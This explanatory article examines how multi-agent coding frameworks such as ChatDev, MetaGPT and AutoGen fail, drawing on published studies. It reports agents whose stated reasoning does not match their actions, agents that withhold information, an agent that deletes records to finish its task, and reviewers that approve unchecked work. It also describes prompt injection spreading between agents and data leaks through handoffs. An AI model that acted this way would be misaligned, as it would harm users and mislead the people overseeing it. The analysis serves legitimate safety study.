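# Safety failures in multi-agent software-development frameworks such as ChatDev and AutoGen

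## How role-playing agent teams write software

A multi-agent software-development framework is a program that uses several language models to build one piece of software. It gives each model a job, such as programmer, reviewer or tester, and passes messages between them until they produce a program that runs. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen, the best known of the early frameworks, all came out in the summer of 2023. A user describes the program they want in a sentence or two, and the models plan, write, critique and test it, usually without anyone stepping in.

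A model can make a mistake that the next one builds on, or run a destructive command on a real computer. It can also read an instruction that someone has planted in a web page and pass it to another model that is able to carry it out. In each case the harm spreads through the same messages that carry the useful work, so it helps to know first which models exchange messages, what each one sees, and which can run code.

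A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an *agent* when a surrounding program gives it a role, keeps a memory of the conversation for it and, often, connects it to tools. The framework sets the role by putting a *role prompt* before the conversation, with standing instructions about the agent's job, what to look out for and what form its answers must take. A *tool* is ordinary software, such as a web search or a Python interpreter, that the agent can start by writing a request in an agreed format. Several agents working on one task make up a *team*, and a *handoff* is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. Some teams have an *orchestrator*, an agent that decides which agent acts next. Any team that tests its own programs also needs an *executor*, the agent or component that runs code. The agents can all use the same model, and ChatDev's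 published experiments used GPT-3.5 for every role.

### A calculator's way through ChatDev

A user might ask ChatDev for a body-mass-index calculator. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) based the process for such a job on the waterfall model, in which each stage of software development finishes before the next begins. The process has three phases (design, coding and testing) divided into five subtasks. Each subtask is a conversation between two agents.

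One agent in each pair, the instructor, sets out what to do next, and the other, the assistant, does it and replies with a proposed solution. Qian and colleagues used pairs because two agents reach agreement more simply than a larger group does. The two role prompts are mostly symmetrical, covering the goal of the subtask, the role, the available tools, the rules of the conversation and the conditions for ending it. The rules are necessary because agents that only exchange replies tend to switch roles, repeat instructions or send fake answers.

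The design phase comes first. An agent playing chief executive talks with one playing chief technology officer to decide what the program is for and how it should look (Lin, Chen and colleagues, *Think-on-Process*, 2024). For the calculator, they might agree on a window with two input boxes and a button.

Coding takes place in two conversations. In the first, a programmer agent turns the design into Python files. In the second, the two agents fill in any stubs left in the first draft. The wording of the role has a surprisingly large effect on the program. When the programmer's role prompt included a preference for graphical interfaces, ChatDev produced programs that had them. When Qian and colleagues removed the roles, it produced basic command-line programs instead.

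Testing also has two conversations. A reviewer agent first reads the code without running it and tells the programmer what to change. The most common complaint, 34.85% of the discussion in the GPT-3.5 experiments, was that a function had a name but no code. Then the framework runs the program for the first time, and a tester agent works through the resulting error messages with the programmer. Missing modules made up 45.76% of the errors at this stage, which fits the model's tendency to omit import statements. Our calculator might well fail its first run because the programmer didn't import the library that draws windows.

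During a phase, both agents remember their whole dialogue. At the end, the framework extracts the agreed solution, and later agents don't see the rest. Qian and colleagues write this extraction as a function τ. If *M* is the full dialogue of a phase, the next phase begins with τ(*M*), the solutions from earlier phases and a new role prompt. They did this partly because GPT-3.5 could process only a limited amount of text at once, and partly to avoid overloading agents with detail. But the extraction can drop information that later agents need. If the design pair for the calculator discuss whether users will enter pounds or kilograms, but leave units out of the agreed text, the programmer has no way to learn that the question came up.

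A conversation ends when the assistant opens its reply with an agreed marker meaning that the two have reached a solution, when two successive rounds leave the code unchanged, or when the pair reaches the limit of ten rounds. Lin and colleagues write that if the agents agree but the assistant phrases the result in the wrong form, the framework prompts it to reread the dialogue and state the conclusion properly. These are all conditions on the conversation, so it can end even if the calculator gives the wrong answer.

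ChatDev's most distinctive technique is called *communicative dehallucination*. A hallucination is false or made-up output that a model presents as sound, and Qian and colleagues extend the term to code that is incomplete, will not run or does not meet the request. They traced much of it to vague instructions. If the reviewer writes that a dependency is missing, for example, the programmer may guess which one. With dehallucination, the programmer briefly takes the instructor's role, asks for the exact name of the library and the class it needs, and edits the code only after getting an answer. The pair handle one such issue at a time. ChatDev uses the technique in code completion, review and testing.

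Asking questions makes instructions more precise, but the answers usually come from the same underlying model that asked. The two agents get external feedback from the interpreter's error messages during system testing, whereas during review they have only the code and each other to rely on.

### Documents in place of chat

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) thought conversation was the wrong medium for their agents. They compared it to the game of telephone, in which a message gets more garbled with each retelling, and had the agents write documents to fixed templates instead.

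An assembly line of five roles would build the calculator. A Product Manager, which can search the web, writes a requirements document with user stories and a list of features. An Architect turns that into a list of files, data structures and interface definitions. A Project Manager divides up the tasks, an Engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests. The agents communicate by publishing documents to a shared message pool instead of chatting. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work once all of them have arrived, but it can in principle retrieve anything in the pool. An Engineer unsure about units could therefore look up the original requirements document, whereas ChatDev's programmer can't look up the discussion behind its design.

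The Engineer can also run code. Hong and colleagues added this after finding that their first versions, which relied on agents reading the code, missed errors. The Engineer writes unit tests and runs them. When a test fails, it compares the failure with the requirements, the design and its own earlier attempts, then tries again, up to three times. With GPT-4, the change raised scores by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, two standard sets of short programming problems. However, if the Engineer gets the body-mass formula wrong in its code, it is likely to repeat the mistake in its test, which would then miss the error.

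### AutoGen and the question of who speaks next

ChatDev and MetaGPT each provide a preset team of agents modeled on a software company. AutoGen, which Microsoft researchers built with university colleagues, is a toolkit for building agent teams of any kind. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic arrangement in which an assistant agent writes code and a *user proxy* agent stands in for the person. The proxy can ask the human for input. If it gets none, it runs any code in the assistant's message and sends back the result, and the assistant replies automatically. The exchange continues until an agreed stopping word appears or the number of replies reaches a preset limit.

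AutoGen offers a group chat for more than two agents. A manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's message and broadcasts it to everyone. All participants share the same context, so the reviewer, programmer and executor see one another's messages. This shares messages much more widely than ChatDev's paired conversations do.

Later versions gave developers several ways to choose which agent speaks next. The security study *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) compares three. In the round-robin arrangement, the agents speak in a fixed order. In the selector arrangement, a central agent picks the most suitable speaker at each step. Magentic-One adds written planning to central control. In all three, each agent sees at least part of the others' past reasoning and actions.

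Triedman and colleagues also distinguish the work that agents send each other, such as a file's contents or a piece of code, from *status reports* (error messages, notices of success, and progress updates). An orchestrator reads the status reports to decide what happens next, so a report that a file would not open can change what the whole team does, even if no agent has written any code.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of five agents built in AutoGen: an Orchestrator, a web browser agent, a file reader, a Coder, and a ComputerTerminal that runs the Coder's programs and shell commands. The ComputerTerminal contains no language model and runs what it receives.

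The Orchestrator keeps two written records. The *task ledger* lists facts it has been given, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses, followed by a step-by-step plan. The *progress ledger* is the Orchestrator's answers to five questions, which it puts to itself at every step:

- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should go next?
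- What should that agent do?

For the calculator, the Orchestrator would have the Coder write the program and the ComputerTerminal run it, then read the output to decide whether to repeat the process. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once it passes two, the Orchestrator stops, considers what may have gone wrong, rewrites the task ledger and starts again, and the agents clear their memories. A mistaken entry in the task ledger remains after this reset unless the Orchestrator corrects it.

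*Magentic-UI* (2025), a Microsoft successor, keeps the lead orchestrator and progress ledger but involves the user in planning and requires their approval for new plans.

These designs have roughly three structures. ChatDev and MetaGPT are *linear*, with each stage building on the one before. A group chat in which every agent sees the others' messages is *flat*. Magentic-One is *hierarchical*, with one agent directing the rest. A system can also combine these structures, as AutoGen's selector does by putting one agent in charge of an otherwise flat group chat.

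*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Tsinghua University that overlaps with ChatDev's, makes the team's structure configurable. A recruiter agent reads the task and writes descriptions of the experts it needs. The experts then work in one of two structures. In the horizontal structure, every agent offers a decision and the framework merges them. In the vertical structure, which Chen and colleagues recommend for software, a single solver makes a proposal and the others review it until they agree or run out of rounds. The agents carry out the decision, and an evaluator (a person or another agent) compares the result with the goal. The evaluator's feedback can change who is on the team for the next round, for example by adding an interface designer to a team building a calculator.

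### What the builders claimed

The early papers argued that collaboration itself made the software better. In the 2024 version of their paper, Qian and colleagues report that, with all systems using GPT-3.5, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% for MetaGPT and 36% for GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system. Removing the role prompts cut ChatDev's figure to 58%. They concluded that roles and multi-agent cooperation strongly influenced quality.

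Qian and colleagues scored programs on three measures. "Completeness" is the share of programs with no leftover stubs, "executability" is the share that compile and run, and "consistency" is how closely a numerical summary of the code's meaning matches that of the request. "Quality" is the product of the three, and ChatDev scored 0.40 on it to MetaGPT's 0.15. A body-mass calculator that failed to square the height would pass the first two tests, and I see no reason it would lose much on the third. Human judges preferred ChatDev's programs to MetaGPT's in 88% of comparisons, which is harder to dismiss. Even so, Qian and colleagues thought the technology better suited to prototypes than to complex real-world applications, and left safety and robustness as measures for future work.

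Hong and colleagues, who built MetaGPT, found the opposite ranking in 2023. On seven tasks from their own collection, they gave MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25, on a scale where 4 meant flawless code. Each framework scored higher on the test set its own developers had assembled. The results are therefore a poor basis for saying which way of collaborating works better, though they don't mean either group did anything improper.

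The AgentVerse experiments come closer to isolating the effect of using several agents, because they compare a group with a single agent inside the same framework. On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 83.5% when it reasoned step by step, 87.2% as a single agent with AgentVerse's execution and evaluation stages, and 89.0% as a group. Most of the gain over step-by-step reasoning therefore came from the added stages. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the group's advantage over the single agent is three problems. With GPT-3.5, the group did slightly worse than the single agent on mathematics, in part because agents with correct answers abandoned them after wrong feedback from another agent. Chen and colleagues did not see this with GPT-4.

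Wu and colleagues used AutoGen to build a team that answers questions about supply chains, in which a Writer produces code and a separate Safeguard checks it before a third agent, the Commander, runs it. They tested the team on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, against a single agent that both wrote and checked the code. Splitting the jobs improved the F1 score for spotting unsafe code (a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms) by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo and by 8% with the stronger GPT-4. They also warned that more agents might bring new safety challenges, and that letting agents run code or install packages could be risky.

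By 2024, the goal had moved from writing small programs to doing general computer work. Magentic-One, using GPT-4o and o1-preview, solved 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research tasks on which people score 92%. In a GPT-4o version, replacing the full Orchestrator with a simple mechanism for choosing which agent speaks next lowered performance by 31%. Fourney and colleagues also tested the team with some agents removed. When a task required running code but the Coder and ComputerTerminal were gone, the file reader read the program and worked out what it would print. This ingenious workaround is also a small warning that a team that loses a tool may try to do the task another way.

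### Where the projects stand in 2026

The version of ChatDev described in the 2023 paper, a virtual software company, is now a legacy product on a maintenance branch. The project's page dates its replacement, OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0*, to 7 January 2026 and describes it as a general platform where users configure teams of agents, without writing code, for jobs such as data visualisation, 3D modelling and research. The ready-made workflows still include a template called ChatDev_v1.

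In October 2023, two months after its public release, ChatDev added support for Docker, which runs programs in a sealed-off environment. In June 2024, MacNet replaced the single chain of agents with branching networks that support teams of more than a thousand. In May 2025, the researchers introduced a "puppeteer", an orchestrator that uses reinforcement learning, or rewards for good outcomes, to learn which agents to call and in what order. This moved the project, which began with fixed pairs of agents, towards central control as well.

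Microsoft released AutoGen 0.4 in January 2025 and described it as a complete redesign of the library. Two of the original authors, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, lead a separate community fork called AG2. Microsoft later stopped developing new features for its own version. Atlan's *What is AutoGen*, a software vendor's guide, dates the last feature release to 30 September 2025 and the announcement to 2 October. Microsoft promised at the time to continue bug fixes and security patches, as VentureBeat reported in *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. The notice on Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository now describes the project as community managed and directs new users elsewhere.

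The Microsoft Agent Framework combines AutoGen's ways of coordinating agents with Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft toolkit for business software. Microsoft released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026 with a promise of long-term support (Microsoft, 2026). The framework keeps the old team structures, and a Microsoft post from February 2026 lists sequential, concurrent, handoff and group-chat patterns, with an optional human in the loop. The name "AutoGen" doesn't identify exactly what a study tested, because the 2023 library, the redesigned version 0.4 and AG2 are different code. A result for one may not hold for another.

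Teams of agents have also begun to connect to products that people use for coding. Microsoft's framework works with GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, and with Anthropic's Claude, so a developer can place either in a team. OpenBMB offers a connection that lets OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, use an existing ChatDev team or assemble a new one for the job.

The extent to which the software industry had adopted such teams is less clear. Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 academic and industry studies in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* and judged that practical adoption was at an early stage, held back by inconsistency, cost and hallucination. Their searches ended in June 2025 for academic papers and September 2025 for industry sources, before the release of ChatDev 2.0 and the first production release of the Agent Framework.

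## What makes a failure a product of collaboration

Blaming a failure on collaboration means claiming that the outcome would have been different without it. If a team of agents delivers a body-mass calculator that gives wrong answers because the model behind every role has the formula wrong, the collaboration is not the cause, since one agent working alone would have written the same bad program.

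That suggests a counterfactual test, in which a failure counts as a *collaboration failure* if one agent with the same model, tools and information would not have failed in the same way. The single agent must have everything the team had between them, so a stand-in for Magentic-One would get the browser, the file reader and the terminal. Otherwise the test would count failures that come simply from having more tools as collaboration failures. A single agent that crashes where the team would have deleted a folder has not failed in the same way.

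Model outputs vary from run to run, so repeating a task once provides little evidence. The test therefore compares failure rates over many runs. If a team fails in a particular way in a share *p*(team) of its runs, and the single agent does so in a share *p*(solo), collaboration accounts for *p*(team) − *p*(solo). The difference is negative if reviewers catch more failures than handoffs introduce.

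An investigator who has only the *trace* of one failed run, the full record of the team's messages and actions, can't make that comparison. For such cases, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, set out four criteria, developed for agents doing office work. The investigator has to find the point where roles meet, show how it contributed to the failure, show that the failure broke a rule the organisation needed to hold, and cite the steps in the trace that prove it. A handoff contributes if it changes the error's content, standing, reach or consequences, or if a check at that point was meant to stop the error and didn't. Merely passing an error along doesn't count. If one agent invents a figure and another repeats it word for word, with its hedges and attribution intact, Ma and colleagues call that a single-agent failure plus transport.

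The two methods can disagree. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, several customer-service agents could each approve payments of up to $20, but together they could give a customer no more than $40 a quarter. In one run, the payments had already reached $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and then the service-recovery agent read $50 and paid $15. Ma and colleagues count this as an interaction failure because the breach came from payments by several roles. But both agents knew the total, and a single agent with the same ledger might well have overspent too. The four criteria can show that collaboration contributed to a failure without showing that a single agent would have avoided it.

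### Four failures that look alike

The calculator's simplest failure is an *uncaught error*, in which the programmer forgets to square the height and the reviewer approves the code. By the counterfactual test, this usually isn't a collaboration failure, because a single agent with no reviewer would have made the same mistake. Ma and colleagues would count it if it did real damage, since the reviewer was supposed to catch it. Their view is somewhat persuasive when a person relies on the approval, because people check a reviewed program less carefully than an unreviewed one.

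In a *breakdown between agents*, each agent does reasonable work with what it has, and the failure arises at the handoff. For example, the calculator's programmer wrongly assumed kilograms because the agreed design left out the units. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more alarming, invented example. An agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

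A *compromised agent* is one whose instructions an attacker has changed. An attacker can do this to an agent working alone, so the compromise itself isn't a product of collaboration, but what other agents then do because they rely on its messages may be.

Finally, an agent can pass on *outside content as a teammate's word*, even though nobody has changed its standing instructions. It reads a web page and reports what it found, and the next agent treats the report as a colleague's finding or request. This is *prompt injection* if someone planted the text so that an agent would obey it as an instruction, but an out-of-date tutorial can have the same effect without an attacker. Replacing a compromised agent may fix the problem, whereas an agent that passes on whatever it reads will do so again with the next bad page. Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, makes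 a related distinction in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). The paper separates agent compromise from "goal hijacking", in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect an agent without fully taking it over.

### When a bug becomes a safety matter

Most bugs are just poor performance. A calculator that won't start, for example, only wastes the user's time. A bug becomes a safety matter when it damages, or is likely to damage, something beyond the program the user asked for, such as people, data, money or other systems. Whether it does can depend entirely on who uses the program. A wrong formula that would be a nuisance in a homework exercise is dangerous in a clinic that uses it to set drug doses.

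Harm can also come from the building process. If a tester agent wipes a folder on the user's computer, it has done damage even if the calculator the agents are building works perfectly, so task success is a poor measure of safety. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2025 Microsoft white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes a hypothetical agent that adds records to a database. When storage runs low, it deletes the existing records to make room. The agent completes its task but causes serious harm. This is not a collaboration failure, because the agent acted alone.

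Ma and colleagues therefore record separately whether something went wrong along the way, whether it broke the rule in question, whether the damage reached the outside world, and whether the team finished its task. These results can differ widely. In an experiment about a sales discount, the team caught 60 of 96 errors introduced at handoffs before they reached the customer.

### The argument that teams create new failures

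People who think that teams fail in ways of their own are relying, roughly, on this argument:

1. An agent is readier to act on a teammate's message than on the same words from outside.
2. Handoffs strip out doubts and the origin of information.
3. Some agent in the team can act on the result, for example by running code.
4. So a team can do things that no single agent with the same model, tools and information would have done.

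*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models available in July 2025. Seventeen (94.4%) carried out a harmful request made directly, 15 (83.3%) did so when the request came from a planted document, and all 18 did so when another agent asked. The three models that resisted the document therefore complied with another agent. Trust between agents made models more likely to comply in this experiment, but the best objection to blaming collaboration is that 15 models obeyed the document with no other agent involved. A single agent with tools also mixes trusted and untrusted text, and it often fails to tell instructions from data.

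How much weight agents give a message may also depend on who sends it. Ma and colleagues had agents review a false claim that an outside vendor had caused a service outage. Across ten models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, reviewers officially blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over them. A follow-up of 48 runs tested the title and the power separately. Power raised the overall error rate by 25 percentage points, though with so few runs this could be chance (*p* = 0.07), and the title alone didn't raise it. So calling an agent "chief technology officer", as ChatDev does, may not be enough to make the others defer to it.

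The evidence that agents lose uncertainty when they pass information on is stronger. In the discount experiment, a finance manager tentatively supported 18% off, but nobody had approved it. Agents in several roles turned the discussion into summaries, database entries and an email to the customer. In 137 of 146 cases (93.8%), the first summary lost or misstated how certain the information was. In 38 of 150 runs, the agents sent an email that wrongly described the discount's status.

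Yet a single agent summarising its own notes can drop a "probably" too. Errors about whether anyone had approved the discount also rose from 2.1% in the first summaries to 28.7% in the customer database, where an agent had to fill in a status field. This suggests that the form's design matters at least as much as the number of agents. In a team, however, the next agent may see only what the previous one wrote, while one agent doing the whole job could still have the manager's words in its context when it wrote the email. MetaGPT's shared documents and AutoGen's group chat reduce this problem.

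A lone coding agent with an interpreter also has the power to act, and splitting up the work can even make a system safer if the agent that reads web pages cannot run code. But when the work is split, the agent with the power to act may not know whose request it is serving. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Ma and colleagues tested it with an assistant that passed an employee's question to a specialist in human resources, finance or security. The specialist could see records that the employee could not, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist had a channel for checking what the employee could see, but didn't use it for that purpose in any run.

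That rate is for the team only, so it doesn't show how a single agent with the same access would have behaved. When Ma and colleagues made the handoff carry the employee's permissions, the leak did not occur in any of 20 new runs with one model. This indirect evidence shows that the handoff mattered, though a lone agent might still have leaked the data in another way.

The conclusion that "no single agent would have done it" is too strong. It is nearly impossible to prove, because a single agent run often enough will do all sorts of strange things. It is easier to defend the claim that some harmful outcomes are more common when agents work together. Other outcomes may be rarer. Reid and colleagues point out, for instance, that several agents can correct individual errors by voting. Only measured comparisons with single agents can show whether teams are less safe overall.

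### Three invented cases

Suppose a team of agents builds a currency converter. The programmer rounds too early, so the program loses a few cents on each conversion, and neither the reviewer nor the tester notices. If the same model working alone makes this mistake just as often, it is an uncaught error rather than a product of collaboration. It is only a performance problem unless, for example, a business uses the program to bill customers.

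Another team writes a script to tidy a photo collection. The design agents agree that the script may delete duplicates only after the user confirms, but the programmer receives just the instruction "delete duplicates". The programmer writes the script without a confirmation step, and the executor tests it on the user's real photos. The resulting harm is a product of collaboration because a single agent would have had the condition in its own conversation, and in repeated runs a single agent nearly always asks before deleting.

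In a borderline case, a browsing agent reads an old tutorial that recommends turning off a security check to install some software. It reports to the programmer that the installation requires turning off the check, and the programmer complies. A single agent reading the tutorial might notice its age, or it might also turn off the check. Suppose that in 100 runs of each, the single agent turns off the check 40 times and the team 70 times. Collaboration then accounts for about 30 of the team's 70 failures, but nobody can tell which 30. An investigator using Ma and colleagues' criteria could attribute many more than 30 to the handoff, because the programmer couldn't see the source whenever the report left out the tutorial.

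### How published risk analyses draw the lines

Reid and colleagues come closest to the counterfactual test. They use a single agent as the baseline and separate existing failures that teamwork makes more or less common from new ones that arise only in groups. Their slogan is that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe collection of agents. They list six ways for teams to fail:

- errors that cascade from agent to agent
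- miscommunication
- blind spots that agents share because they use similar models
- pressure to conform
- wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do
- conflicting goals

Shared blind spots fit the test awkwardly. If five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same scheme, a single detector would have missed it too, but the agreement among the five makes the wrong answer look well checked. Reid and colleagues also leave out hostile agents and how severe the consequences are, so their list covers breakdowns much better than it covers compromised agents.

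Bryan and colleagues divide failures into "novel" and "existing" by whether they are new compared with AI systems that don't act as agents, not by whether they require collaboration. Their novel failures include the agent that deletes old database records, which needs no teammates, and their existing failures include losing track of where data came from, which in their example happens in messages between agents. Microsoft's 2026 update adds a failure that does require a team, "inter-agent trust escalation", in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have and the orchestrator fails to check.

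*Navigating the Risks*, a survey by Gan, Yang and colleagues (2024), examines ChatDev directly. It sorts threats by whether they come from the input, the model, or a combination of the two. Gan and colleagues argue that ChatDev, compared with a single agent, lets malicious input spread from one agent to the next, and that the consequences can be worse because the framework runs code during testing. They also expect frequent exchanges between agents to amplify small hallucinations, but say that these exchanges produce more detailed requirements. They acknowledge that the combined effect is hard to estimate. They ran no experiments on ChatDev and based their claims on its design and on other people's studies. A breakdown such as the lost units, where the input is harmless and neither agent has reasoned badly, also doesn't fit easily into their categories.

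Other analyses cover a wider range of systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is the most relevant to a software team, whose agents normally share a goal. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) moves from the failures of individual agents to risks that nobody can trace to a single component. OWASP, a group that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has separate entries for insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents (2025).

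Ma and colleagues also applied their criteria to 100 existing traces from seven frameworks, about half of them made with GPT-4o. An auditing agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reported interaction failures in 29, including 2 of 18 traces from ChatDev, 3 of 19 from MetaGPT and 4 of 9 from Magentic-One. Often a later agent had treated an earlier agent's error or doubt as an established fact or a completed step. The auditor may have missed some failures because it could not assume rules or role instructions that were absent from the logs. If these counts are even roughly right, most failures in ChatDev's small programming jobs have causes other than handoffs between agents.

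## Failures that arise with no attacker

Agent teams often produce programs that don't do what the user wanted, even when the request is ordinary and nobody is attacking them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces of teams at work and sorted what went wrong into 14 *failure modes*. Much of the later research uses their list, called MAST.

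The traces come from seven frameworks: ChatDev, MetaGPT, Magentic-One, AG2 (the community fork of AutoGen), HyperAgent, OpenManus and AppWorld. The tasks cover coding, mathematics and general computer work. The models come from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all old by 2026. Cemri and colleagues changed many figures between versions of the paper, and the October 2025 figures replace the earlier ones.

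### Reading 150 traces

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers read raw material, name what they find and group the names as they go, rather than starting with a list of failures to look for. Six experts worked through 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Several of the experts then labelled the same traces separately and rewrote the definitions where they disagreed.

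Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what luck would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of judgments on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators could reach high raw agreement by marking every failure mode "absent" without reading the traces.

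Because there were too many traces to read by hand (1,642), Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some worked examples and had it label them. The model matched the human labels 94% of the time, for a kappa of 0.77, which is good for an automatic annotator. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. However, each trace needs 14 judgments, so 6% disagreement means nearly one disputed label per trace, and small differences between failure modes deserve little weight.

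Cemri and colleagues put the 14 modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | 11.8% | The team breaks a requirement the user stated |
| | Disobeying the role | 1.5% | An agent takes over another agent's job |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% | The team redoes work it has finished |
| | Losing the conversation | 2.8% | An agent falls back to an earlier point in the discussion |
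| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | The agents miss the conditions for ending |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | The dialogue begins again and loses its progress |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | An agent carries on with unclear or missing information |
| | Drifting off task | 7.4% | The team ends up working on something else |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% | An agent has something others need and doesn't pass it on |
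| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | An agent receives advice and doesn't use it |
| | Reasoning that doesn't match action | 13.2% | An agent reasons its way to one step and takes another |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% | The team finishes before the work is done |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody checks the result, or not all of it |
| | Wrong verification | 9.1% | An agent checks the result and gets the answer wrong |

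The percentages are shares of all the failures the annotator labelled, and one run can contain several. So the 9.1% for wrong verification doesn't mean reviewers wrongly approved 9.1% of programs.

The name of the second group is a little misleading, because only two of its failure modes, withholding information and ignoring a teammate, require a teammate. Together they make up less than 3% of the labels. A lone agent can also drift off task, or reason its way to one action and then take another, which is the most common failure in the group. Working in a team may still make the other modes more common, but these counts include no single agent for comparison.

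### How errors get past the other agents

Agents rarely withhold information from each other, but Cemri and colleagues give an example from an AppWorld run. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor and tried the email address anyway. The supervisor never asked what the login required, and the agents gave up after repeated errors.

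Different causes can make information go missing like this, and they produce the same symptom. The agent that had the fact may have withheld it, the recipient may have ignored it, or the framework may have cut it from the conversation. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, telling an agent to pay closer attention to messages won't help if the framework removed the fact before the agent could read it.

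A mismatch between reasoning and action is far more common, at 13.2% of the labels. It is a particular problem in a team because agents that see another agent's explanation may take it as a description of what that agent did. Suppose the programmer agent on a photo-sorting job writes that it will list the duplicates first, then sends the executor a command that deletes them. A reviewer agent that reads the explanation will find nothing wrong with it.

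Verification is the last safeguard, but it can miss basic errors, as ChatDev's attempts at chess show. One request specified a two-player game that takes moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4" for moving the queen to d4, but ChatDev produced a program that required pairs of coordinates. A reviewer could have caught this by checking the program against the request.

In another of the paper's examples, a chess program passed review because the reviewing agents checked that the code compiled but did not play a game or compare the program with the rules of chess. A compiler catches a missing bracket but not a bishop that moves like a rook, because that code is still valid Python. The rules of chess are widely available online and surely in the model's training data, but the reviewers had no instruction to test the program against them, for example by trying an illegal move to see whether the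 program rejected it.

Cemri and colleagues therefore want checks at several levels, including one that asks whether the finished product does what the user wanted. They found that frameworks with an explicit verifier tended to have fewer failures overall, though a verifier was far from guaranteeing success.

In the Wordle example, ChatDev failed to follow instructions. Wordle is a game in which players guess a five-letter word that changes every day. When asked for a standard version, ChatDev wrote one that drew on a small fixed list of words. The request may have been too vague, so the researchers tried a more explicit prompt that ruled out a fixed word bank. ChatDev used a fixed list again, and the new program had additional errors.

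Cemri and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in how the team of agents interprets requirements. The example rules out an unclear user request as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the model, since GPT-4o working alone might also have used a fixed list.

### ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same programs

ChatDev failed on 66.7% of the tasks in ProgramDev, a set of small programs that Cemri and colleagues put together, and MetaGPT failed on 60%. Both used GPT-4o. The difference between them means very little because the test set is so small.

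The rates are far below the 88% in ChatDev's own tests with the weaker GPT-3.5. The tasks were different, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the 88% includes every program that ran, whether or not it did what the user wanted.

The two frameworks also failed in different ways. MetaGPT had 60% to 70% fewer failures of system design and inter-agent misalignment than ChatDev, but roughly one and a half times as many failures of verification. This is consistent with their designs. MetaGPT's fixed documents leave agents less room to go off task, swap roles or lose track of the conversation, while ChatDev spends two of its five subtasks on review and testing. A single failure rate hides this difference, which matters to buyers because agents that visibly go off task are easier to supervise than agents that deliver unchecked work on time.

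### Two repairs to ChatDev

If the way a team of agents works causes failures, changing it while keeping the same model should reduce them. Cemri and colleagues tested this on ChatDev with GPT-4o, using an earlier set of 32 ProgramDev tasks on which unmodified ChatDev succeeded 25.0% of the time.

The first repair changed only the prompts. Junior agents had been ending conversations before the senior agent's requirements were addressed, so the new prompts clarified each role's duties and gave the senior agent the final say. Success rose to 34.4%. The second repair changed the workflow, which had moved straight through the phases. The work now returned for another round until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the programmer had addressed the reviews, up to a maximum number of rounds. Success rose to 40.6%.

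The paper's "+9.4%" and "+15.6%" are therefore percentage points. ChatDev went from 8 working programs out of 32 to 11 with the better prompts and to 13 with the loop. The loop increased the number of working programs by more than half, a good result given that the model stayed the same, but 19 programs still failed. On HumanEval's short problems, where ChatDev already scored around 90%, each repair added less than 2.5 points.

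A loop helps only if the agent checking the work can tell good work from bad. If the chief technology officer checks only that the chess program compiles, it will approve the program after one round. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that such tactical fixes are not enough and that teams need deeper structural changes, such as stronger verification and standard message formats.

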